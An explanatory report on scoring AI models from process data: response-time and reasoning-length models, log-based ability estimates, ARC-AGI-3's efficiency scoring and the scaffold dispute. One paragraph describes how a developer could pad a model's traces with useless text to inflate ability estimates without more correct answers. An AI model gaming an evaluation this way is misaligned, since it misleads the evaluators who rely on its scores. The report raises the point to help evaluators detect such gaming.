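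Wang also asked whether longer attempts at the same puzzle were more likely to succeed. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models produced longer traces on failed attempts. A set of intuitive reasoning problems gave a similar result, although the result for people was not statistically significant. On a third task, about relations between things, correct attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. This result is uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors on the task.

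Comparing attempts at the same puzzle matters because hard puzzles take longer and produce more failures. In the human data, that effect almost completely hid the benefit of persistence, so a simple comparison of all right and wrong attempts showed hardly any difference in time. The same problem affects the surgery study, where four of the six systems answered faster on the questions they got right, which may just have been the easier ones.

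People's failed attempts seem to have been shorter because some people gave up early. The fastest quarter of those attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Failed model traces on these puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length. The models seem to have continued where some people would have stopped. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. To find out whether a particular model's longer attempts fail more often, an evaluator would have to run it many times on each puzzle.

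An unusually long trace may therefore signal a wrong answer, and rewarding it as thoroughness would be a mistake. Comparisons between models can show the opposite pattern. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 open models on mathematics in *Latency-Response Theory Model* and found that the more capable models tended to write longer reasoning.

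## Estimating ability from accuracy and process data together

If more capable AI models tend to write longer reasoning, the length of a model's reasoning is evidence about its ability before anyone marks its answers. Educational testers similarly use people's response times to make ability estimates more precise, without awarding points for being quick or slow. The times help most when a test is short.

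### One equation for answers, one for times

The most popular method, according to *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, is the hierarchical model from *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2007). It gives each test taker $i$ an ability and a speed. The probability of a correct answer to item $j$ depends on ability:

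$$P(X_{ij}=1)=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\Phi\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

As in the two-parameter model, $\theta_i$ is ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. The new parameter $c_j$ is the chance of getting the item right by guessing, perhaps 0.25 if there are four options. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve much like the one in the two-parameter model.

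The time $T_{ij}$ that the test taker spends on the item depends on speed:

$$\ln T_{ij}=\beta_j-\tau_i+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N\!\left(0,\tfrac{1}{\alpha_j^{2}}\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the test taker's speed, and $\beta_j$ is the item's time intensity, or how much work it takes. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation, which is smaller for items with a larger $\alpha_j$. The equation uses the logarithm because a few response times are usually very long, and logarithms make the distribution more symmetrical. If a typical AI model writes 2,000 tokens on an item, one with a speed of 0.5 would write about 1,200 and one with a speed of −0.5 about 3,300.

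The item needs its own time parameter, called time intensity, because a longer time doesn't always mean slower work. Van der Linden imagines one person who adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds and another who adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds (*Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, 2009). The second person took longer but may have worked faster. The longer sum is also hardly more difficult, so difficulty can't replace time intensity in the equation.

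The last part of the hierarchical model describes how ability and speed vary across the population of test takers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_i\\ \tau_i\end{pmatrix}\sim N\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\,\sigma_\tau\\ \rho\,\sigma_\tau&\sigma_\tau^{2}\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

Ability and speed follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. Both have mean 0, the standard deviation of ability is 1, and the standard deviation of speed is $\sigma_\tau$. Their correlation is $\rho$. If $\rho$ is negative, slower test takers tend to be more able. The difficulty of items and the time they take follow a similar distribution, so a tester can also estimate whether harder items tend to take longer.

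The hierarchical model measures the combination of speed and ability that each person showed on the day, and assumes that both stayed constant during the test. It doesn't include the speed–accuracy trade-off, because that concerns what one person could do at different speeds. Van der Linden reports a check of whether speed stayed constant on an American accountancy exam, where items took about a minute on average. People's speed hardly changed, apart from a warm-up effect of at most 1.3 seconds. An evaluator can meet the assumption with an AI model by keeping the effort setting fixed, and should treat the same model at high and low effort as two test takers.

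The hierarchical model also assumes that once a test taker's overall ability and speed are known, the time spent on an item is unrelated to whether the answer is right. *Improving precision of ability estimation* points out that this may be false, and that the leftover variation in times may contain further information about ability. For example, an AI model's traces might run long mainly on the questions it gets wrong. The hierarchical model would use the traces' average length and ignore that pattern.

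### A worked estimate

Suppose the correlation between ability and speed is −0.6 across AI models, and a new model is one standard deviation slower than average. Before looking at its answers, an evaluator can calculate its expected ability and the variance around it:

$$E(\theta)=\rho\times(-1)=0.6,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta)=1-\rho^{2}=0.64$$

Without the information about speed, these would be 0 and 1.

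Now suppose the model's answers alone suggest an ability of 0, with an error variance of 0.5. To combine the two sources, the evaluator weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.6/0.64+0/0.5}{1/0.64+1/0.5}\approx 0.26$$

The variance of the result is 1 divided by the total precision, or about 0.28, so the standard deviation is 0.53. If the evaluator had ignored speed, the estimate would have been 0 with a standard deviation of 0.58. This simplified case treats the model's speed as known exactly. In practice the evaluator estimates speed from the times, which adds some uncertainty.

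The benefit doesn't grow with the length of the test. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the precision of the ability estimate in their own version of the model:

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^{2}}+\sum_{j}I_j(\theta)$$

$I_j(\theta)$ is the information that the answer to item $j$ provides about ability. The first term is 1.56 with a correlation of −0.6 and 1 with no correlation, so using speed adds 0.56 to the precision. In the example, the answers have a precision of 2. If they came from 20 equally informative questions, each contributed 0.1, so speed adds as much precision as between five and six extra questions. The gain would be the same on a benchmark with 500 such questions, so joint estimation is most useful for expensive evaluations with few tasks.

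The estimate shifts from 0 to 0.26 because of how other models behave, not because of anything this model got right. A second model with the same answers but average speed would get an estimate of 0. If the evaluator had fitted the correlation to a different group of models and found +0.3, the slow model's estimate would be −0.11. A model that is slow for a reason unrelated to ability, such as a verbose writing style, gets a less accurate estimate with a smaller stated margin of error.

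Correlations between ability and speed do vary this much among people. Van der Linden collected estimates from several tests:

| Test | Correlation between ability and speed |
|---|---|
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 |
| Quantitative section of the GMAT, a business school admission test | −0.25 |
| Arithmetic test for American military recruits | 0.04 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 |
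| American accountancy exam | 0.30 |

Van der Linden's explanation is that more able people manage their time better, so they speed up when the time limit is tight and slow down when it is generous. If so, an evaluator can't assume that the correlation between speed and ability on one test will hold on another. The same caution seems sensible for AI models, because a different token limit could change the correlation.

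Comparing average times is also a poor way to find the correlation between ability and speed. Van der Linden (2005), in an earlier version of the paper that introduced the hierarchical model, describes an adaptive test, in which software chooses each question according to how well the person is doing. Ability and speed were uncorrelated, yet more able people spent substantially more time on the test because the software gave them harder questions, which took longer. An evaluator who compares average trace lengths of AI models that answered different questions could make the same mistake.

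### Using whole logs instead of times

A response time is one number, but an action log can contain hundreds of events, and the evaluator may not know which of them reflect ability. *Accurate Assessment via Process Data* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't require choosing those events in advance.

The method first turns each log into a short list of numbers, called features. Zhang and colleagues start with Tang and colleagues' measure of the distance between action sequences. By this measure, the run that broke the airline's policy was closer to the textbook run than the search run was. Multidimensional scaling then represents each log as a point, with similar logs close together, and the point's coordinates become the log's features. The researchers add the item's score to the features so that no information about the outcome is lost.

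They then do the following for each item $j$:

1. Estimate everyone's ability from the answer to item $j$ alone.
2. Use a regression to predict this estimate from the log features of all the other items. Call the prediction $T_j$.
3. Use another regression to predict the usual ability estimate, based on all the answers, from $T_j$ and the answer to item $j$.

The final estimate is the average of the predictions from step 3 across the $J$ items. If $\hat\theta_Y$ is the usual estimate and $Y_j$ is the answer to item $j$, it is

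$$\hat\theta_X=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}E\big[\hat\theta_Y\mid T_j,\,Y_j\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared error of $\hat\theta_X$ is never larger than that of $\hat\theta_Y$, whatever the person's true ability, under three assumptions:

- Monotonicity: the abler people are, the higher the average estimate from each single item.
- Local independence: among people of equal ability, the answer to item $j$ is unrelated to how they worked on the other items.
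- Exponential family: the features follow a type of distribution in which one number can summarise everything they reveal about ability. This is a technical condition.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that step 2 filters out the many irrelevant details in the logs, such as whether someone double-clicks on buttons. Under local independence, the other logs can predict the answer to item $j$ only because both depend on ability. If double-clicking is unrelated to ability, it won't help the prediction and gets no weight. They then prove that $T_j$ keeps everything the other logs reveal about ability, including what the answers to those items reveal.

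Step 3 removes noise. Suppose two people have the same $T_j$ and the same answer to item $j$, but the usual method estimates one person's ability at 0.2 and the other's at 0.6. Since $T_j$ and the answer contain all the available information about ability, the difference between the estimates must be chance. Giving both people the average, 0.4, removes it. The Rao–Blackwell theorem guarantees that such averaging can't increase the expected squared error.

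The guarantee applies to exact averages, but a tester has to estimate the regressions from data. In simulations with three items, Zhang and colleagues found that the new estimates consistently had smaller errors than the usual method's when there were 2,000 simulated people, but sometimes had larger errors when there were 200 or 500. This is a serious limitation for AI evaluation, where few studies test even 200 models.

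### The PIAAC results

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on the 14 computer problem-solving items in PIAAC, the survey of adult skills. They used the logs of 2,304 people in five countries who had attempted every item. Nobody knows these people's true abilities, so the researchers randomly divided the items into two sets of seven, estimated ability from one set, and checked how well the estimates matched the answers to the other. They repeated this with 50 different divisions.

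Two items with logs gave about as good a match as five without, and four with logs did at least as well as seven without. The match improved most for people whose two estimates disagreed, and for them the estimate that used logs was the better predictor.

The researchers also read the logs of the 20 people whose two estimates differed most. Most of the ten whose estimates fell had succeeded inefficiently, for example by reading every row of a long spreadsheet instead of sorting or searching it, or by typing out a list of email recipients instead of pressing "Reply to all". Of the ten whose estimates rose, several had written the right email to the right people but never pressed "Send", and four had sorted the emails in the wrong folder. It seems fair to treat such slips as bad luck, at least if the aim is to predict how someone will do next time.

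This is strong evidence of precision, but weaker evidence that the estimates measure the right ability. The items in both sets used similar simulated software, so anyone familiar with spreadsheets and email had an advantage on both. If the logs reflect that familiarity, they will improve predictions for the other seven items. That is acceptable in PIAAC, where familiarity with digital tools is part of what the items measure. In a test of scientific reasoning that used a spreadsheet, the same improvement could come from familiarity with spreadsheets, which the test wasn't meant to measure.

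Marking people down for inefficient methods may also be unfair, since they may not know that their method counts. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether testers should tell them. Similarly, an AI model told only to complete the task might have used a quicker method if the instructions had asked for one.

### How training can break the independence assumption

Local independence is a stronger assumption for AI models than for people. It requires that, once ability is taken into account, a model's habits on other items be unrelated to its success on a given item. But the training that gives a model its writing style can also affect its score in ways unrelated to ability.

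Suppose two families of models are equally good at mathematics. The first learned in training to box every final answer. The second sometimes omits the box, and the grading program reads only boxed answers, so it marks one in ten of the second family's correct answers wrong. Boxes in a model's other traces then predict whether its answer to item $j$ is marked correct, even among models of equal ability. The regression in step 2 therefore gives weight to boxes, and the final estimate favours the first family for its formatting. Checking the estimate against other items won't reveal the problem, because the same program grades those too.

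Memorised answers could have a similar effect. If a developer trained its models on a benchmark's published solutions, those models may share a recognisable style and an unfair advantage. The style then predicts success on that benchmark, so another developer's model that happens to write the same way receives a higher ability estimate.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be biased if local independence fails, and say they have no practical way to test whether it does. Still, an evaluator can look for problems by treating model families as groups. Hwangbo and colleagues use process data to find out why groups of people with similar ability perform differently on an item, and whether the reason is irrelevant to the construct. In the example above, such an analysis might show that nearly all of the second family's lost points come from traces without boxes. In that case,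 the evaluator should fix the grader before using the traces to adjust any model's ability estimate.

### Reasoning length as response time

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues applied van der Linden's approach to AI models. Their Latency-Response Theory model replaces response time with the number of tokens an AI model writes before its final answer, so a "slow" AI model is one that writes a lot, even if it runs on fast chips. It drops the guessing parameter and lets the strength of the relationship between speed and token count vary by item, but otherwise keeps van der Linden's structure.

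They tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of competition mathematics questions. More capable models tended to write more on all four sets, which produced a strongly negative correlation between ability and speed. The correlation was weakest on MATH500, the easiest set, and strongest on the hardest.

The main evidence for the method is a prediction test. The researchers pooled 100 questions from the three harder sets and used 100 models to estimate the item parameters. They then estimated the other models' abilities from 80 questions at a time and predicted whether those models would answer the remaining 20 correctly. The average error was 0.183 when the estimate used both answers and lengths, and 0.269 when it used answers alone. For example, the error is 0.183 when the predicted probability of success is 0.817 and the model succeeds.

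The joint method did better in all five rounds, by margins ranging from 0.013 to 0.156. One reason to be cautious about the size of the improvement is that absolute error rewards overconfident predictions, which squared error would not. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, predicting 0.7 gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while predicting certain success gives only 0.30. Part of the improvement could therefore come from predictions that are more extreme rather than better informed.

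The other reason is that the answers-only method seems to have been unstable with so few models. If almost every model fails a question, the question's estimated difficulty can grow without limit. When Xu and colleagues used only 50 models to estimate the item parameters, the answers-only results were unusable, while the joint method still gave valid estimates. With 75 models the answers-only method did slightly better than the joint method, and with 100 or more the two performed similarly. Van der Linden's version uses prior distributions that keep item parameters within a reasonable range. Adding these to the answers-only method would have made the comparison fairer.

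The researchers also divided MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions, estimated every model's ability from each set, and added up the variances of the estimates. The total was 2.01 for the joint method and 2.34 for answers alone, a reduction of 14%. They call this "validity", which is misleading because it measures how consistent the estimates are from one set to another, which educational testers call reliability. A score based on trace length alone might do well on this test, since wordy models are probably wordy on all five sets, but it would not be an acceptable measure of mathematical ability.

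### Three Qwen models

The joint method changed the ranks of many models. Xu and colleagues discuss three Qwen models, which they tested on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME competition. The ranks below are among these three only.

| Model | Right answers | Average reasoning tokens | Rank from answers alone | Rank from answers and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
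| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

Instruct overtook Thinking despite answering one fewer question correctly, which the researchers attribute to Instruct's longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B wrote far more than either but stayed last, and they present this as a sign that longer reasoning doesn't automatically raise a model's score. Qwen3-32B got as many right answers as Instruct, so the particular questions it solved must have counted for less.

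The answers give little support for either order. A difference of one question in 30 is about 3 percentage points, while the standard error of a score near 50% is about 9. A modest difference in length can therefore determine the ranking, which would probably surprise users of a leaderboard.

The token limit also complicates the comparison. The researchers stopped each model at 10,240 tokens, and Qwen3-32B's average of 8,333 suggests that it hit the limit on many questions. In those cases the recorded length is shorter than the full response would have been, and the answer may be wrong only because the model didn't get to finish. A higher limit could change both its score and its apparent speed.

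### Should longer reasoning raise a score or lower it?

The Latency-Response Theory model tends to give a higher ability estimate to an AI model that writes more than others with similar answers. Efficiency scores do the opposite. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, extra actions lower the score. Zhang and colleagues also estimated lower ability for people who took unnecessary steps. The same long run could therefore raise a model's result under one method and lower it under another.

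Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things. Across models, those that write more may be more able, as Xu and colleagues found. On a given problem, though, the longer attempts may be the ones that fail, as in Wang's study of ARC puzzles. Both can be true if, for example, a strong model averages 6,000 tokens and a weak one 2,000, but each writes twice as much when it gets stuck. A higher average length then suggests a more able model, while a trace that is unusually long for its model suggests a wrong answer. The joint method uses only the difference between models.

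Xu and colleagues recognise that some models may reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, which would break the assumption that one correlation fits every model. This matters most on questions that almost no model solves, where correctness barely separates the models but length still does. The researchers count being able to separate models by length as an advantage of their method, but it is an advantage only if the models that write the most on these questions are making progress.

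The correlation can also change over time. The researchers estimated it from fairly small open models, and some of the shortest traces came from models that couldn't produce a sensible attempt at the hardest questions. If developers train later models to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, the most able models could produce the shortest traces, and an evaluator still using the old correlation would mark them down for an improvement. Many models in the sample also belong to the same families, so they weren't independent, and Xu and colleagues suggest extending their method to allow for this.

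Developers could also exploit the correlation. Suppose that one standard deviation of speed in the worked example corresponds to a doubling of trace length. A developer could then raise an average model's estimated ability from 0 to 0.26 by adding useless text to double the length of its traces, even if the model got no more answers right. Evaluators would notice this if they compared the estimate with the plain accuracy score, which is a good reason to publish both.

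The disagreement over the sign arises partly because evaluators want to measure different things. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can solve hard problems, long reasoning is indirect evidence, and its sign depends on the models being compared. If the construct includes efficiency, long reasoning lowers the score by definition, and no correlation is needed to decide the sign. An evaluator who carelessly combines the two could raise a model's ability estimate for writing more and then lower its overall score for the same tokens. The hierarchical model already estimates ability and speed separately, so evaluators can easily report both and let readers decide how much they care about speed.

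Some other kinds of evidence are more clearly linked to higher or lower ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right and wrong answers with probabilities from the models. If two models choose the right option, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.40, the first result is presumably stronger evidence of knowledge. But training can make a model overconfident as well as wordy.

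Evaluators could also use length to choose the questions but not to calculate the score. Van der Linden, in *Using response times for item selection in adaptive testing*, updates the expected ability after each response time so that the software can pick a more suitable next question. An AI evaluator could do the same with trace lengths, then base the final estimate on the answers alone. If the assumed correlation were wrong, the model would get some questions too easy or too hard for it and the estimate would be less precise, but the model would not gain or lose credit for the length of its reasoning.

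## Combining completion and efficiency in one score

A leaderboard has to rank models in a single order, but separate scores for completion and efficiency don't always produce one. An evaluator can combine the scores by setting a minimum standard of efficiency, adding them, or multiplying them, and the choice of method can change which of two models ranks higher.

Suppose a game has five levels that players must finish in order. Later levels are harder, so level 1 is worth 1 point, level 2 is worth 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Each level also has a baseline, the number of moves a typical person needs to finish it. Agent A finishes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of moves on each. Agent B finishes the first three levels in exactly the baseline number of moves but never finishes the fourth, so its completion score is 6 out of 15, or 40%.

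In the table, efficiency is the baseline divided by the agent's moves, averaged over the levels it finished.

| Design | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results | 100% complete, 50% efficient | 40% complete, 100% efficient |
| Minimum standard: within 1.5 times the baseline | 0% | 40% |
| Minimum standard: within 3 times the baseline | 100% | 40% |
| Weighted sum: half completion, half efficiency | 75% | 70% |
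| Product of completion and efficiency | 50% | 40% |
| Product with efficiency squared | 25% | 40% |

A minimum standard works well when a real limit exists, such as a customer's budget. Without one, the result depends on which threshold the evaluator chooses, and an agent gets no extra credit for exceeding it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts how many targets in a maze benchmark an agent solves within a step limit. It also reports a squared efficiency score, in which a solution that uses the whole limit earns 49 points out of 100.

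A more serious flaw of the weighted sum is that efficiency can make up for not finishing. An agent that matches the baseline on level 1 and then gives up would score 53%. Multiplying completion by efficiency gives the same agent 7%, because an unfinished level adds nothing to the score, however few moves the agent made. Robotics researchers score navigation with a measure of this kind, called Success weighted by Path Length, and ARC Prize drew on it for ARC-AGI-3.

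### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and bases its official scores for AI models on 55 others.

If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the agent took to finish it, the level score is

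$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula from the official scoring software. The formula printed in the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's text sets the maximum at 115%.

The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. If the agent finishes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, it is

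$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The total score is the average over all games. Agent A earns 0.25 on every level, so it scores 25%, while agent B scores 40%. The first term in the formula is a ceiling. As *Witness* (2026) explains, a fast level can make up for a slow one but never for an unfinished one. If B had been fast enough to earn 1.15 on each of its three levels, the weighted average would be 46%, but its score would stay at 40%.

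ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels vary so much in length. In one game, people need about 50 actions for level 6 and fewer than 5 for level 1, so if actions were totaled across levels, a small mistake on level 6 would outweigh the agent's whole performance on level 1. ARC Prize also gives later levels more weight because the early ones are tutorials, which an agent might pass by luck.

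ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as any command, move or input that affects the state of the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts as an action. Reasoning and tool calls do not count, so an agent can write a simulation of the game and try thousands of moves in it, and only the moves it finally plays in the real game are counted. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that plans with search programs of this kind. In one run, it typically took 77% of the baseline number of actions on the levels it finished.

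### Whose efficiency is the baseline?

About ten members of the public played each game for the first time. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it used the second-best player's number of actions as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. In April, it changed the baseline to the median player's and raised the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the scoring. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, so players who made that choice scored low against a baseline as strict as the second-best player's result. Second, players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. For example, someone who is fast on four levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on level 3 would score 85% with the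 old cap and 97% with the new one.

The change of baseline can matter just as much. If the second-best player needed 30 actions and the median player 45, an agent that took 60 would score 56% now, compared with 25% under the old rule. ARC Prize reported that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but frontier models were scoring below 1% at the time, so that figure is a poor predictor of the effect on later models.

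The "median human" is the median among people who finished the level, and many people didn't. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished the game. Only 2 of 12 players finished the game sp80. The rule picks the slower of two finishers, so one person's play would set the baseline for the last level. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beats them all. An AI system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical participant.

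Other features of the test make the baseline easier to beat. Participants had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they solved, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. Pressing a key to see what happened was therefore often easier than working it out. A model that can reason without a time limit between actions has the opposite incentive. ARC Prize could measure this effect by paying a new group of players for using fewer actions.

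### Is the squared penalty too harsh?

ARC Prize squares efficiency because an agent would otherwise get half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person, which ARC Prize considers too generous. It wants the score to separate near-human play from clearly worse play, and to penalise agents that try moves blindly until something works.

That is a reason for a penalty steeper than a simple ratio, but not for an exponent of exactly 2. Agent A, which finished the game slowly, scores higher than Agent B, which played three levels well, until the exponent reaches about 1.3, and B leads beyond that. A's result is better evidence that an agent can work out unfamiliar games, because A worked out all five levels. B's lead is easier to defend under ARC Prize's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, though B never acquired the skill that level 4 required.

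The scores at launch would have been very low even without squaring. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, mainly because it couldn't finish levels. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so every finished level earns at least 4% of its weight. The model's weighted completion was therefore at most 12.5%, and its score without squaring would have been at most 2.5%.

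The limit may distort scores more than the squaring does, because players have to finish the levels in order and an agent stopped on one level may be unable to play the rest. ARC Prize imposed the limit because full runs cost tens of thousands of dollars, and calls its effect negligible, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway. But suppose an agent would need six times the baseline on level 2 and would play the other four levels at the baseline. It would score 87% without the limit and 7% if stopping it on level 2 ends the game.

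### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no frontier model had reached 1%. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 the highest score among them, 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features.

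The standard scaffold discards a model's reasoning after each action, except for the notes the model chooses to write. The other scaffold, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

The effect of the scaffold had already caused a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold difference, larger than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

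François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but scaffolds built for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize had results from one such scaffold, which researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes scores harder to compare, but he accepted this as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost.

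ARC Prize now publishes results for both scaffolds. The table combines each model's best score from ARC Prize's *Results*, standard scores from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the September scores for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

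The best scores are almost equal, but the standard scores differ by more than 30 points. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard scaffold and third on best scores. The standard scaffold probably tests note-taking as well as puzzle-solving, because a model that leaves something out of its notes has to work it out again. That may be part of what the benchmark is meant to measure, since ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. But a low standard score is weak evidence that a model can't learn the games.

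### More reasoning for less money

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
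| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the adapter, every increase in effort lowered the cost, and the maximum setting cost 26% less than no reasoning. The standard scaffold showed much the same pattern, except that low effort cost less than medium and scored worse than no reasoning. Costs probably fell because they depend on the number of turns as well as the reasoning in each one. An agent that thinks for longer before moving may need fewer turns, while a stuck agent keeps adding to the cost with each move until it reaches the limit.

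The scaffold affected the score more than the effort setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the adapter with no reasoning effort beat Astra in the standard scaffold at maximum effort by 34 points. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it also used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

A model can also be more efficient than people in actions but less efficient in cost. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run covered 55 games and cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra was about 25 times as expensive. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity would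 cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

These figures are compatible because an action count measures how much experience of the game a player needed, while the cost measures how much computation the developer sold. Experience matters more when each attempt is risky or slow, as with a robot that can break things. Cost usually matters more to someone paying for a model to work in a harmless simulation.

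### What the efficiency term adds

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to play less efficiently than people, even on games it could finish. It found instead that a frontier model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. If so, differences in scores come mostly from which levels a model finishes and little from the efficiency term.

The term mattered much more in the 2025 trial version, where several agents searched almost at random. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that one agent finished 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Another crashed often and finished only one level, in 79 actions, but scored 3.70%. Counting levels alone would have rewarded the first agent for brute force. The composite score avoids that, though it is hard to believe that the second agent was more capable.

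For the strongest models, the cap removes most of the remaining information. An agent reaches the 115% cap by taking about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so one that takes half as many as the baseline scores no higher. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 62% of the levels the agent finished were at the cap. *Tycho* (2026) compares two systems that finished every level, one with 14.5% fewer actions than the other, and notes that the official score only partly reflects this difference. *VISTA* reports total actions alongside the score for the same reason.

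Completion and efficiency don't always go together. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* took more actions than the human baseline on about a third of the levels it finished. In *Tycho*, one version of the system used 57.2% of the baseline actions on the levels it finished, while another finished four more levels and ranked higher against human players. A combined score doesn't show when completion and efficiency diverge. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on the levels it finished but left levels worth 37% of the total unfinished.

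ARC Prize rightly argues that completion alone would not show how efficiently Astra learned the games. However, the evidence for its efficiency is the separate comparison of action counts, not the score of 98.6%. The limit of five times the baseline already rules out most brute force, so ARC Prize could report weighted completion within that limit alongside the ratio of actions. The main risk is that developers who care only about completion would have no reason to reduce actions further once under the limit. A tighter limit, such as twice the baseline, would reduce that risk but also fail more agents that understand a game and explore it slowly.

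## Testing a process score before relying on it

Most process scores depend on a judgement, such as whether a step was valid or whether the agent broke a rule. The count of an agent's moves in ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, because anyone can recount them. A judge model usually makes the judgement, and its mistakes can favour one agent over another. Six tests can reveal such mistakes, and an evaluator should not use a score that fails any of them.

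### Agreement with human graders

The evaluator first compares the judge's verdicts with people's. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has a good design for this. Three experts independently labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same instructions, completion criteria and database records as the judge. If the experts had known more than the judge, a disagreement might have come from the judge's lack of information rather than its ability.

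The experts also have to agree with each other. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators read 18 physics solutions by AI models. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first error. If a score depends on locating the first error, experts therefore need to settle the disputed cases before anyone compares a judge's answers with theirs.

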